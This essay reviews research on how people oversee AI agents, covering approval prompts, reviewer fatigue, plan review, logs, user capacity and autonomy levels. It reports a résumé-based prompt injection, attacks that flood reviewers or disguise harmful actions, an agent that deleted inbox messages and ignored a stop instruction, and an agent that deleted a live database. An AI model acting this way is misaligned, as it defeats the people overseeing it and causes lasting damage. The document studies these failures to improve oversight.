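Even a user who reads every prompt may lack the information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. These reports cannot show how often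 approval works, because nobody files one when a user prevents the damage.

Sometimes no description of an action is enough for the user to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed may lie outside the action. For example, an agent's request to email a spreadsheet to a supplier seems harmless unless the user knows that the agent pasted staff salaries into the file ten steps earlier.

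Developers' own accounts are more favourable than the experiment's results. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Clearly dangerous commands should have prompted the same closer look from Anthropic's testers, which suggests that people overestimate their own care or that it lapses during long sessions.

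### What independent experiments found

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who do not work in software. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including email, a trip to the airport and some purchases. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Each participant used one of three permission systems:

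| Who decides | Average number of prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves or refuses every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10 | 54% |
| The user sets rules beforehand: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% |

People did much better in this study than in Anthropic's experiment. The prompts described consequences in plain language, with the amount or recipient where relevant, whereas a coding agent's prompt may show only a technical command. The study took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to tire. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants often had something to refuse, and Bainbridge would expect attention to hold up under that condition.

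The two studies also measured different things. An action that goes beyond the request isn't necessarily harmful, and some participants may have been glad of it. When the assistant asked about every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. But preference doesn't explain every approval, since participants who set rules before the task began later approved 24 of 56 actions that they had said the assistant should never take.

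The rules gave less protection mainly because people chose "ask" for 81% of them, which left the decision until later, when they usually said yes. Yan cautions that the three systems differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show that writing rules makes people less careful. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three systems, so a company can't test its oversight by asking users whether they feel in control.

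Deception makes approval harder still. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one, a hidden note in a résumé led the agent to recommend the wrong candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that anything was wrong. An approver usually relies on the agent's account of what it is doing, and in these tasks that account was misleading. Warnings often increased participants' trust in the agent, perhaps because a warning looks like evidence of openness. They worked better when they interrupted the task and were easy to check.

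### Would fewer requests help?

An obvious response is to ask people less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and contrasts a system that refers five actions a day for review with one that refers five hundred. In its model, where the reviewer tires, referring more actions can make an agent less safe.

If an agent makes 500 requests and one near the end is dangerous, a user who reviews them all has about a 5% chance of refusing it, going by the late-session rate. If a filter instead shows the user only the ten most suspicious requests, and has an 89% chance of including the dangerous one, the user is still fresh and refuses it about 17% of the time when it appears. The overall chance of refusal is then 0.89 × 0.17, or about 15%. That is three times better than reviewing everything, but automatically blocking all ten requests would stop the dangerous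 one 89% of the time. Automatic blocking therefore looks better unless the user has information the filter lacks, or the filter blocks so much legitimate work that users turn it off. Anthropic reports that its classifier blocked only 0.4% of actions in ordinary internal use, so excessive blocking may be manageable.

In Yan's experiment, participants who received ten prompts blocked no more overreach than those who received eighteen. This is a reason not to expect too much from reducing the number of prompts, although the session was probably too short for fatigue to matter much. People also have to recognise what is wrong with an action when they look at it.

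Better timing of checks has clearer benefits for getting work done. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model that weighs the time a check takes against the time needed to redo work after an unnoticed error. In an experiment with 48 people, an agent that paused at the model's checkpoints cut completion time by 13.54% compared with one that asked for confirmation only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. However, the model minimises time, so it gives no special priority to stopping before an irreversible action. A payment or a permanent deletion needs a checkpoint even if it slows the task.

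*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that oversight of individual actions is "already showing strain". The alternatives it suggests include having agents flag irreversible actions and report uncertainty, and letting people change a proposed action instead of only accepting or rejecting it. It also describes attacks that could flood reviewers with requests until they stop reading them, or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. Developers could counter flooding by having the software pause the agent after an unusual number of requests, because asking the user again would only help the attacker.

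### Are people better consultants than approvers?

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual actions. This difference alone is not enough to conclude that people think harder about plans, or that a developer should therefore make users consultants instead of approvers.

The figures alone don't support that conclusion. A plan has many parts, and a user can reject it over any one of them. If a plan had 16 steps and the user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the user would reject it 39% of the time without being any more attentive. Users also reject plans because they want improvements. A user who asks for a different file layout is giving useful direction but hasn't necessarily caught a dangerous mistake.

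*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review more directly. The researchers asked 248 people to use an agent in a simulation to complete six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking travel. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could correct its actions as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

Editing helped when a plan had an obvious fault. In one task, the agent had put two payments into a single step, so it missed one. Nobody who had to accept that plan got a correct result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But people also damaged good plans. In another task, the agent's plan was perfect, and the success rate was 89% to 95% when people left it alone but 75% to 82% when they could edit it. Across the six tasks, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans.

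People were also poor judges of which plans to trust. For the three tasks with flawed plans, at most 27% of any group judged the plan's reliability correctly, compared with at least 75% for the three tasks with good plans. Most participants seem to have trusted any plan that looked plausible.

In one task, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and correcting it during the work raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%. People reviewed the plan before the agent chose the itinerary, so even an excellent reviewer would have missed the error.

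For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company, and found a related weakness. The developers put effort into planning with their agents, for example by breaking work into small pieces and writing key parts of the code themselves. Many then treated the plan as an accurate guide to what the agent had done, to avoid reading all the code. This saves time when the agent follows the plan, but a user who has approved a good plan may be less likely to notice when the agent departs from it.

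None of these studies compares consultants with approvers on the same mistakes. Participants in the study by He and colleagues edited plans directly, which is closer to Feng and colleagues' collaborator role. Plan review is still useful because it lets people correct a misunderstanding before it affects the rest of the work. It protects against dangerous actions only if something else keeps the agent to the plan, such as software that blocks any tool or destination not listed in it.

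### What can an observer do?

An L5 observer has only activity logs and an off-switch, so to prevent harm they have to be watching, recognise the problem and press the switch before the damage is done.

Few people watch agents for long. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored agents in real time, and most looked at an agent's reasoning only when something prompted them to. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a task taking too long, and otherwise checked the finished code. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents when necessary. These findings are compatible, because someone can step in occasionally without following every action. The longest Claude Code turns last over 45 minutes, which exceeds the half-hour limit that Bainbridge gave for watching a display where little happens. An agent's log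 usually shows more activity than such a display, but the important lines may be as rare as the events on it.

People who do watch an agent can struggle to keep up. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing agents on websites designed to manipulate their visitors. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Human oversight still made the agents less vulnerable to manipulation, largely because participants stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. An off-switch can therefore work if someone is watching closely and is willing to lose some legitimate work.

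Reading the log afterwards removes the time pressure, but the reader still has to find any mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, one participant ordered a pizza and side dishes. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket contained two.

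For the third study, the researchers redesigned the log to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Participants then had to decide whether the agent's answers were correct:

| | Original log | Redesigned log |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

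The difference in accuracy was too small to mean much, but people who missed an error were noticeably more confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that logs which list and summarise an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability". The samples were small, but the participants' only job was to check answers, half of which were wrong, so an observer who expects the agent to succeed would probably miss more errors.

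Speed sets a firmer limit on what people can do. The participants needed about four minutes to identify a wrong answer, while the agent at PocketOS deleted a live database in nine seconds. Bainbridge accepted manual shutdown only where operators had several minutes to work out what was happening before they needed to act. If a failure could develop within seconds, the plant needed a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not be built. The same rule would work for agents. An off-switch is reasonable protection against an agent that is slowly wasting money or drifting off its task, but not against one that can do lasting damage in a single step.

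The off-switch also has to work. Yan describes how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A written instruction works only if the agent obeys it, so a real off-switch would have to cut the agent's access to its tools whatever the model did next.

Observers have more time to intervene when actions are reversible, for example through write staging. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also recommends trial runs and recycle bins. If deleted files stay recoverable for a week, an observer who reads the log the next morning can still restore them.

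Observers also need to stay able to recognise bad work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers before their attention fades, training them to notice fatigue and giving them ways to keep up their skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Employees overseeing an AI agent might similarly do a sample of its tasks themselves, though this would use up some of the time the agent was meant to save. Bainbridge also thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

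## How much depends on who the user is?

Suppose the online shop's refund agent sends the same approval request to two employees. One has handled complaints for years and can open the customer's whole order history. The other started on Monday, sees only the agent's summary, and has a manager who wants the queue cleared by lunch. The agent is at L4 and has the same agentic profile in both cases.

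The two cases differ in user capacity, meaning whether the user has the knowledge, attention, time, information, controls and authority that the role requires. Neither framework has an entry that would record this difference. Feng and colleagues rate the interaction between user and agent, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the agent.

### Where the frameworks mention users' abilities

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues consider users' expertise and skill learning when they advise designers on matching levels to tasks, and they worry about disengaged approvers. But none of this changes an agent's level, which depends on the role the developer has assigned to the user.

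The proposed certificates have the same gap, since they cover the agent and its environment but not its user. A developer who sold a bookkeeping agent to accountants and later to the general public might therefore not need a new certificate.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assume in their autonomy grades that the principal can do what the grade requires. At A.2, the principal "must remain engaged and be ready to take control at any time". If the principal doesn't know how to take control, the agent keeps its grade but has no effective supervisor. They come closest to addressing who the user is when they discuss rules for particular sectors and suggest that classroom assistants may need stronger guardrails to protect children. Those guardrails would help in a school, but a general-purpose agent's profile would stay the same if a child used it at home.

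The omission matters partly because lowering an agent's autonomy doesn't always make it safer for an unskilled user. An L1 operator has to plan the whole job, while an L4 approver only has to judge the steps that the agent submits. Moving a beginner from L4 to L1 removes the risk that the agent will act on its own bad plan, but the beginner then has to make a good one. The best level for a given user depends on whether they can plan the job or judge the agent's steps.

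### The wrong fly

A case from a computational biology laboratory shows how much a supervisor may need to know. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe fieldwork with a team of biologists and computer scientists who test agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks.

In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies walking to compare their speed when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory normally calculates averages for each fly, then averages those across the group. The agent produced a tidy file, and its figures fell within the margin the team had set for a correct answer.

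When the team reviewed the agent's method, they found that it had measured one fly and used it to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a less typical fly, the same shortcut could have produced a false finding.

An approver who saw only the output file would have had no reason to reject it. Catching the mistake required someone who knew the laboratory's method, could see what the agent had done and had time to reconstruct it. Passi and Singh generalise from cases like this to four conditions for effective oversight:

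- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the user can see and interpret its intermediate steps as well as its output.
- **Control:** the user can direct the agent, for instance by limiting its tools or data.
- **Intervention:** the user can stop or correct the agent in time.

Intervention depends on the other three. Passi and Singh think developers concentrate on intervention and, to some extent, control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. They cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. The user could observe everything in principle, but few people would read that much to check an answer naming two cities.

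Specialist knowledge can make observation much quicker. In another task, an agent had to classify a fly's leg as planted or swinging. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which alternate when a fly walks, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they didn't, he knew something had gone wrong earlier. But even he could miss an error with this check. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks right.

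Passi and Singh also argue that users without enough authority or resources become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They cite OpenAI, which told users "you're always in control" when it launched ChatGPT's agent mode. If a company says this but gives users no practical way to follow what the agent is doing, it has made them responsible without giving them the means to exercise that responsibility.

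The fieldwork supports the points about knowledge and observation better than the one about blame. The researchers in the laboratory designed the tasks, could rerun them and had plenty of authority, and nobody blamed them for the agent's mistakes. They also examined test runs afterwards rather than supervising an agent during a working day. Two other papers reach similar conclusions, the interviews with developers by Dhanorkar and colleagues and the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, but Passi is an author of both, so the three sources are not independent. Still, it is unfair to blame someone for a failure they could not have prevented, though it remains unknown how often companies do this.

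### Does expertise improve the result?

The largest body of evidence on users' expertise comes from coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, and judged whether the user had achieved their goal. "Verified success" required both a judgement that they had and at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code.

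| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, sessions that ran into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels. Novices also gave up more often when a session ran into trouble, with 19% of their troubled sessions failing without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

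Occupation mattered much less. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and people in other jobs in about 26%. In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group. Expertise could matter more than occupation because it was rated for the task, not the person's career. An experienced engineer asking a first question about the language Rust counted as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by specifying exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and noticing when it broke one.

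A rule that only qualified programmers may supervise coding agents would therefore exclude many capable people. It would also admit some programmers who know too little for the task. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts rely too heavily on AI just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

The figures may overstate the link between expertise and success, because the model inferred both from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, and one sign of verified success was a passing test. A user who asked for tests was therefore more likely to be rated an expert and to have a success the model could verify, even if the software was no better. How the session went could also affect the expertise ratings, since users were rated lower when Claude tended to correct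 them. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation group, but that doesn't remove the overlap in evidence between the two ratings. This problem affects the gap in partial success less, because partial success didn't require hard evidence such as a passing test, so expertise probably does make some difference.

Success also doesn't mean that the user supervised the agent safely. A user can get working software without noticing that the agent deleted something else. The experiment in which 1,053 testers mostly approved a dangerous command measured supervision more directly, but all the testers were paid professionals, so it can't show how novices would compare.

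Expertise also affected how much the agent did at a time. A typical novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Measured by the number of actions between prompts, the expert's sessions would be more autonomous, though the expert may also have been better able to judge the work. This measure therefore doesn't show whether an agent was well supervised or neglected.

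The user also matters outside coding. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for AI agents that bought and sold on their behalf in an experimental market. The results varied with the characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions, and these characteristics mattered at least as much as the information or code the agents shared. Outcomes were, if anything, more spread out than when people negotiated for themselves. People given the same agent therefore get different results, and a certificate for the agent alone would miss part of the difference.

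### Users with less control

There is much less research on children, older people, disabled people and workers with little authority, and most of it is about what they want from an agent rather than whether they can catch its mistakes.

Blind users have difficulty observing agents that operate a computer, because these agents often require the user to watch screenshots or changes on the screen, as Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are We There Yet?* They built an interface that works with screen readers, which read the display aloud, and eight blind people used it on their own computers for three weeks. The agent, running on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of the 1,258 commands that participants gave it in 12 desktop applications.

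Current models would probably do better, but some of the failures show why a user needs to be able to check the agent's work. When asked to set custom margins in Microsoft Word, the agent wrongly reported that the option didn't exist. When asked to save a file as a PDF, it selected the format but never pressed the final button. A sighted user might notice that the dialogue box was still open, while a blind user would need the software to convey this in another form. If the agent has a visual activity log, both users are nominally observers, but only the sighted user has a practical way to monitor it.

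The participants wanted the agent to explain its plans and to ask for confirmation before actions that were hard to undo, such as deleting content. Some kept it away from banking, passwords and personal documents. Students who took part in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gave an agent wide autonomy to find files and make plans but wanted it to ask for confirmation before sending email. The two groups seem to have wanted control over much the same things, but they differed in whether ordinary products let them exercise it.

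Children, too, often prefer AI that makes suggestions and leaves important choices to them, which is close to the operator role. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people, reports this preference. It also reports that AI tools sometimes changed children's work in ways the children hadn't intended and couldn't easily reverse, which led some to abandon their original ideas.

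A child's approval can also be hard to interpret. The review describes minimally verbal autistic children who made choices through AI when it was unclear how much they understood, or when adults influenced the interaction. A click is then poor evidence of what the child wants. The review also warns that smart-home systems could restrict children's activities or favour their parents' decisions. In such a home the parent may be the user, which would leave the child with no role on Feng and colleagues' scale.

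There seems to be no published test of how well older people supervise agents. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), which concerns assistants shared by a household, notes that agentic systems often overlook vulnerable groups and mentions health monitoring for older people as a possible use. Without such a test, it would be a mistake to assume that older users do worse. If knowledge of the task matters more than technical background, as Anthropic's data suggest, a retired accountant may supervise a bookkeeping agent better than a young programmer.

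An agent's mistake does the same harm whether the reviewer missed it or saw it but lacked the power to stop it. No one seems to have measured how often the latter happens. An employer could find out by asking reviewers whether they have ever approved an action they thought was wrong, and why.

### When is approval worth requesting?

A simple calculation shows how user capacity could enter a framework. Asking a user to approve an action is worthwhile when

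p × H × d > c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, H is the cost of the harm, d is the chance that the user catches it and prevents it, and c is the cost of the review. The first two describe the agent and its environment, and d is where the user comes in.

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing $10,000 of harm, and a review costs $5 of someone's time. Without a review, the expected harm is $100.

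| Chance of catching the harm (d) | Expected harm prevented | Benefit after the $5 review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, a fairly good reviewer | $50 | $45 |
| 0.136, the testers' overall refusal rate | $13.60 | $8.60 |
| 0.05, roughly their rate after 50 or more prompts | $5 | $0 |

The agent, the action and the autonomy level are the same in every row, but the review is clearly worthwhile with the first user and pointless with the last. The testers' rates come from coding sessions and may not apply to other work, but they show how much the value of a review can depend on the user.

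The closest published model leaves d out. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, let a stand for the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews. The expected cost per action is then

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where c is again the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β reflects how far errors spread through later actions. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest share of unreviewed actions, a = (c − h)/(2βh), if that falls between 0 and 1. With β at 1.5 and expected harm at 30% of the review cost, for example, the answer is 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of the actions. If h is greater than c, people should review everything.

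Darapaneni and colleagues offer this as a conceptual model and say that nobody has estimated its parameters. The model treats every review as completely effective. In the example above, h is $100 and c is $5, so the model would require a review of every action, whoever the reviewer was. If the reviewer catches only a share d of the harm, however, a reviewed action still causes (1 − d)h on average. If we ignore the spread of errors, the review saves dh. Since h equals p × H, this gives the inequality above. With a tired reviewer who catches 5% of the harm, the original model overstates the benefit of a review by a factor of 20.

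d can be treated as the product of three parts, which correspond roughly to Passi and Singh's conditions. The user has to see the relevant information, recognise the problem and be able to stop the action in time. If the experienced employee at the online shop has a 90% chance of seeing the information, a 60% chance of recognising a bad refund once they see it, and full power to refuse it, d is 0.9 × 0.6 × 1, or 0.54. If the new employee has a 50% chance of seeing the information, a 20% chance of recognising the problem, and feels able to hold up the queue only half the time, d is 0.05. These numbers are invented. Because the parts are multiplied, d is zero for any worker who has no power to refuse, and training can't change that.

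The formula leaves out several things that could change the decision, including the cost of refusing harmless actions. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of them and each refusal costs $200, that adds about $4 to the cost of a review. It is still worth asking the reviewer with d = 0.136, but asking the one with d = 0.05, which only broke even before, now loses about $4 each time.

The formula also leaves out the harm that remains after review. If H rises to $1 million, the expected harm is $10,000, and even the reviewer who catches 5% prevents $500 of it for a $5 review. By the formula, the company should certainly ask. But $9,500 of expected harm remains, so the company would also need a limit that works without the reviewer. The formula compares approval with doing nothing, but it may be better to compare approval with blocking the action automatically.

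The values also affect one another. Sending more requests can lower d, so a developer can't assess each prompt in isolation. The most harmful actions may be the hardest to recognise, especially if an attacker has disguised them. Harm may also fall on someone other than the user, who then has less reason to look carefully. A user who wants the agent to commit fraud has a d of zero for that fraud, however expert they are. Approval can also be worth requesting for reasons other than preventing harm. For example, a child who wants to choose how a story ends should get to choose, even if no ending is dangerous.

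### Should capacity be a fifth dimension?

Adding a user rating to the agentic profile would be the most direct remedy, but it is difficult because a profile describes one agent, which may have millions of users with different abilities. An average rating would hide the people most at risk, and one person's capacity changes with the task and the time of day.

A more workable entry would record the abilities and authority that the role requires. For a database agent at L4, the developer might state that the approver must be able to read database commands, see which system each command affects and have authority to refuse. The organisation using the agent could then check whether its staff meet those requirements. Feng and colleagues' certificates could include the same entry, so that certifying the bookkeeping agent for use by accountants wouldn't automatically cover sales to the public.

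This would also make some designs harder to defend. If a developer had to write "the user must review 500 technical commands a day without losing concentration", the problem would be obvious before anyone bought the product.

### Competence requirements and their risks

Stating a requirement doesn't ensure that anyone meets it. The law can require a person to be competent for a role, as Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act and Britain's rules on drivers' fitness do, and employers could apply the same principle to agents more widely. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing overseers with the expertise to evaluate the output, keeping oversight separate from anyone who benefits when the output is approved, and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Removing those targets might help the new employee with the impatient manager more than a training course would.

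The main objection to competence requirements is that testing users would exclude people, including some with the most to gain from agents. An agent could help a blind person use software that is otherwise hard to operate, but if the test involved following a visual log, they might fail because of the log's design. Requiring a formal qualification would also exclude an accountant who understands the task but has never learned to program.

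Testing also threatens privacy. A company could avoid a formal exam by inferring each user's competence from their behaviour, much as Anthropic inferred expertise from transcripts. Anthropic's classifier also inferred occupations from clues such as file names, vocabulary, legal filings and clinical data. Anthropic used a system designed to protect privacy and published only aggregate results. A product that set permissions for each person would need to keep a judgement about that individual, who might want to see and challenge it.

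Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each decision or stop asking for evidence. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results in performance reviews. Reviewers who knew they were being measured might also learn to wait a few seconds before clicking.

These objections are strongest against a general licence to use agents, which would burden millions of people doing harmless things. They are weaker where an employee supervises decisions about other people. A job applicant, for example, has a good claim to competent oversight, and the employer can train someone or reassign the work without denying anyone access to the technology. Competence requirements therefore make most sense for specific jobs where mistakes can harm other people.

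### Fitting the product to the user

For private users, better defaults look more promising than tests. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) recommends "graduated protections, developmentally tuned defaults" for young people, and treats privacy and participation as rights that the protections must respect. An agent for children could present its changes as suggestions and make every edit easy to undo, without assessing each child's judgement.

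Defaults can also depend on what a user needs to decide. *Morae* (2025) proposes an agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make. The paper also reports a one-week field study of four blind or low-vision people who used an existing web agent. In its example, someone asks an agent to put the cheapest sparkling water in an online basket. The user may still care about the brand or bottle size, so the agent should pause and describe the options before choosing one.

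Passi and Singh suggest different displays for different users. An expert on a high-stakes task may need a detailed record of the agent's actions, while a novice may do better with automated alerts and a simpler summary. This is sensible, but the summary carries a risk. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a clearer log made people more confident when they accepted wrong answers, without making them much more accurate.

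The inequality suggests that adding approval prompts is a poor way to protect novices, because a prompt is least useful to someone who can't judge the action. A novice would usually be safer with an agent that has narrower permissions, saves drafts and blocks the most dangerous actions automatically. An expert could choose wider permissions, with fewer prompts that each contain more detail. If anyone may switch to the expert settings, some novices will do so, so the developer has to decide which limits nobody can remove.

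### Duties on builders and deployers

Defaults depend on companies choosing to provide them. Passi and Singh want to shift the burden of oversight from individual users to the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders would let users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps behind it, and would explain what each control does. Deployers would arrange access to logs before an incident, name who can halt an agent or revoke its access, and give reviewers time and training.

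These duties address the parts of d that users can't change themselves. A careful employee can't create a log that the software doesn't keep, or grant herself permission to stop an agent. Companies are unlikely to take on all these duties voluntarily, because compliance costs money and, as Passi and Singh note, the market often rewards products that finish work without interruption. Someone who uses an agent at home has no deployer to organise training or review, so the builder would have to compensate with tighter default limits.

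A duty to test the product would answer much of the objection about exclusion and privacy, because it would measure whether the design works for a group without grading individual customers. The builder could recruit paid volunteers from each group it expects to use the agent, including beginners and people who use screen readers, and plant a harmful action in a realistic session. If 30 out of 200 volunteers in one group refused the action, d would be estimated at 15%, plus or minus about five percentage points at 95% confidence. The builder could then try a clearer prompt and test again. If the rate stayed that low, the builder shouldn't count approval as the main safeguard for that group, and would need to restrict the agent in ways that don't depend on those users to stop it.

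## Should rules rest on fixed levels at all?

A rule that sets duties by autonomy level assumes that an agent has one level, that it stays there, and that one user fills the matching role. Critics have attacked all three assumptions, and some argue that nobody should build agents at the highest level.

### One agent, several levels at once

The online shop's refund agent violates the first assumption because its level depends on the size of the refund. It is L4 when it asks an employee to approve a $300 refund, and close to L5 when it sends $90 without asking. Labeling it L4 would hide the fact that small refunds go out without approval, and labeling it L5 would treat the large ones as unsupervised.

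This problem arose in military robotics long before language models. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, an independent adviser to the Secretary of Defense, advised the US Department of Defense to stop organising its work around levels of autonomy. The board's task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and found them of little help to designers. A mission consists of many functions, several of which may run at the same time, and people and computers may share each one differently. For example, a drone might fly between waypoints by itself while people interpret its pictures. The division of work also changes between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing.

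The Defense Science Board task force thought engineers had misread Sheridan by treating his levels, which describe how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment, as stages for whole vehicles to progress through. It proposed instead looking at a design from three angles: who is using the automation (a pilot, a team leader or a commander), which phase the mission is in, and what the design gives up in return for more capability. One of its examples shows what an aircraft's autonomy level leaves out. Some drones were designed with 20 continuous patrols in mind, but commanders later wanted 85, around the clock, and supporting a single combat air patrol could take 170 people.

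Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, took up the board's criticism and added a conceptual one. "Autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were fairly self-sufficient but had little self-directedness, because a mistake would have been so expensive that engineers allowed them to do less alone than they could. A machine with the opposite combination has more freedom than it can handle. Neither machine is clearly "higher" on a single scale, so Bradshaw and colleagues deny that levels reliably form an order. They also object that using levels means treating very different kinds of work as equivalent, and that it encourages designers to think of simultaneous activities as a sequence.

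Some of these criticisms apply less to the newer frameworks. Feng and colleagues separate capability from autonomy, which is roughly the distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four scales. Defining levels by the user's role also answers the board's complaint that levels draw attention away from the people working with the computer. The board was judging levels as a plan for developing technology. An essay from Technology and Society on the SAE driving levels similarly argues that a scale makes a poor roadmap if it runs in one direction with no test of whether the destination is desirable. But a regulator can use a level without treating the next one up as progress.

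The criticism extends beyond roadmaps. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) calls the levels used by the US road-safety agency a liability for both regulation and design. The board's point about changing functions also applies to any rule that assigns a whole agent a single level.

The obvious repair is to assign a level to each task. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, treat autonomy as a function of the task, its context and the way the participants work together. Their five levels depend on how much authority an agent has:

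| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing on its own authority |
| AL1 | Make suggestions |
| AL2 | Carry out tasks that others assign |
| AL3 | Also break tasks down and start new ones |
| AL4 | Also change who does what and how they work together |

The levels have been applied to a tool in which several AI agents help a person write and rank software requirements. When the tool is used to write requirements, its "developer" and "quality assurance" agents only send suggestions to another agent, so they are at AL1. When it is used to rank requirements, the same two agents produce rankings that feed directly into the result, so they move to AL2.

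The example shows that a level can change while the software stays the same. It also shows a limit of this scale, because the agents' level rises from the first task to the second even though the person keeps the final say, approving the requirements in the first and voting on the rankings in the second. A regulator who cares about who can stop a mistake would do better to assign Feng and colleagues' user roles task by task. Hasan and colleagues present their work as a vision paper with one illustration, and have not yet specified how task, context and collaboration combine to give a level.

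Per-task levels are still the best answer to the first challenge, and the refund agent's $100 rule is already a simple version. But the whole agent still needs a limit because, as *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* points out, actions that seem safe separately can be harmful in combination, such as reading salary records and then emailing a supplier. A workable rule would limit the agent's overall access and set a level for each class of action, with few enough classes for people to remember.

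### Systems that drift between categories

Even a careful per-task level can go out of date while the software stays the same. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) gives the example of credit-scoring programs that lenders classified as decision support. Human reviewers deferred to the scores more and more, until the programs were in effect making the decisions. Nobody had changed the category, because nothing had prompted a review.

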